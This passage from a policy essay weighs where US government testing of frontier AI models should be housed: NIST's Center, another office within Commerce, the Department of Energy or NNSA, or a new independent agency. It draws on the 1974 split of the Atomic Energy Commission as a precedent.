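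Meanwhile, the White House is acting without a statute. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. This demand resembles a central requirement of the FRONTIER Act. But a president can drop it at any time, and it is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline.

### Which department should do the testing?

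In an April 2026 letter, 26 organisations asked House appropriators for more money for NIST and the Center. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signers called NIST "trusted and impartial" and pointed to the wide use of its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The signers included AI safety groups, universities and the software company Workday, which is some evidence that people who disagree about regulation find NIST acceptable. NIST also already has staff who know how to test models.

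The best argument against letting the Center block models is that companies trust NIST partly because it cannot punish them, and they might lose that trust if the Center had this power. But the Center's lack of authority is also a problem, as the June decisions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models suggested. Establishing the Center in law with $20 million would not require anyone to follow its advice.

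A separate office elsewhere in Commerce could have that authority while NIST kept its role as a neutral source of measurement methods. The head of the office could report directly to the secretary, and the Center's staff and its agreements with companies could move there. The AI Security and Innovation Act calls for a study of this option and of a standalone agency within the department.

Commerce exists largely to promote American business, and some lawmakers worry that this will conflict with safety. Moving the Center within the department would leave that conflict in place and do little to protect the Center from political pressure, since the same secretary would still be in charge. Congress could give the director a fixed term and require the Center to publish its unclassified results. Both changes would probably matter more than where the Center sits within the department.

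Members of the House Science Committee have therefore discussed moving the Center to Energy, Defense or State, according to Transformer's sources. Defense has more expertise in military use, and State in diplomacy. Energy has the strongest case because it has nuclear secrets, classified computers, supercomputing agreements with AI companies, and staff who are used to handling information that could do great harm if it leaked. The Department of Energy AI Act put the workforce of Energy's laboratories at more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, so Energy could draw on specialists the Center could not afford to hire.

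The main objection is that the Department of Energy has its own stake in AI, because its Genesis Mission depends on some of the companies whose models the department would test.

Giving Energy power over AI companies while it runs the Genesis Mission would partly repeat an arrangement that Congress ended in 1974. Until then, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and critics thought it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build. Congress split the commission, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of Energy.

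Energy's supporters could reply that Commerce has a similar conflict, because it promotes exports of American AI. They could also propose putting the tests in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which does not run the Energy Department's civilian science. That would reduce the conflict, but the energy secretary would still oversee both the tests and the Genesis Mission.

A new independent agency would avoid both departments' conflicts. The usual objection is that it would take too long to set up while AI is changing so quickly. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was able to open in January 1975, about three months after President Ford signed the law creating it, because it took over existing staff and rules. A new AI agency could take over the Center's staff just as easily, but the Center has far fewer people, so the agency would still need time to hire. The SAFE draft's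 18-month wait suggests that working within an existing department is not fast either.

A new agency, private auditors or a regulator in Commerce would also still need Energy for nuclear tests. Hashim and colleagues mention no role for Energy in any of the three bills they compare. Congress could fill this gap in a few lines by requiring Energy to test covered models for nuclear risks and give the results to cleared staff at the regulator within a fixed period. President Biden's 2024 memorandum set 30-day deadlines for both steps but provided no money for the tests.
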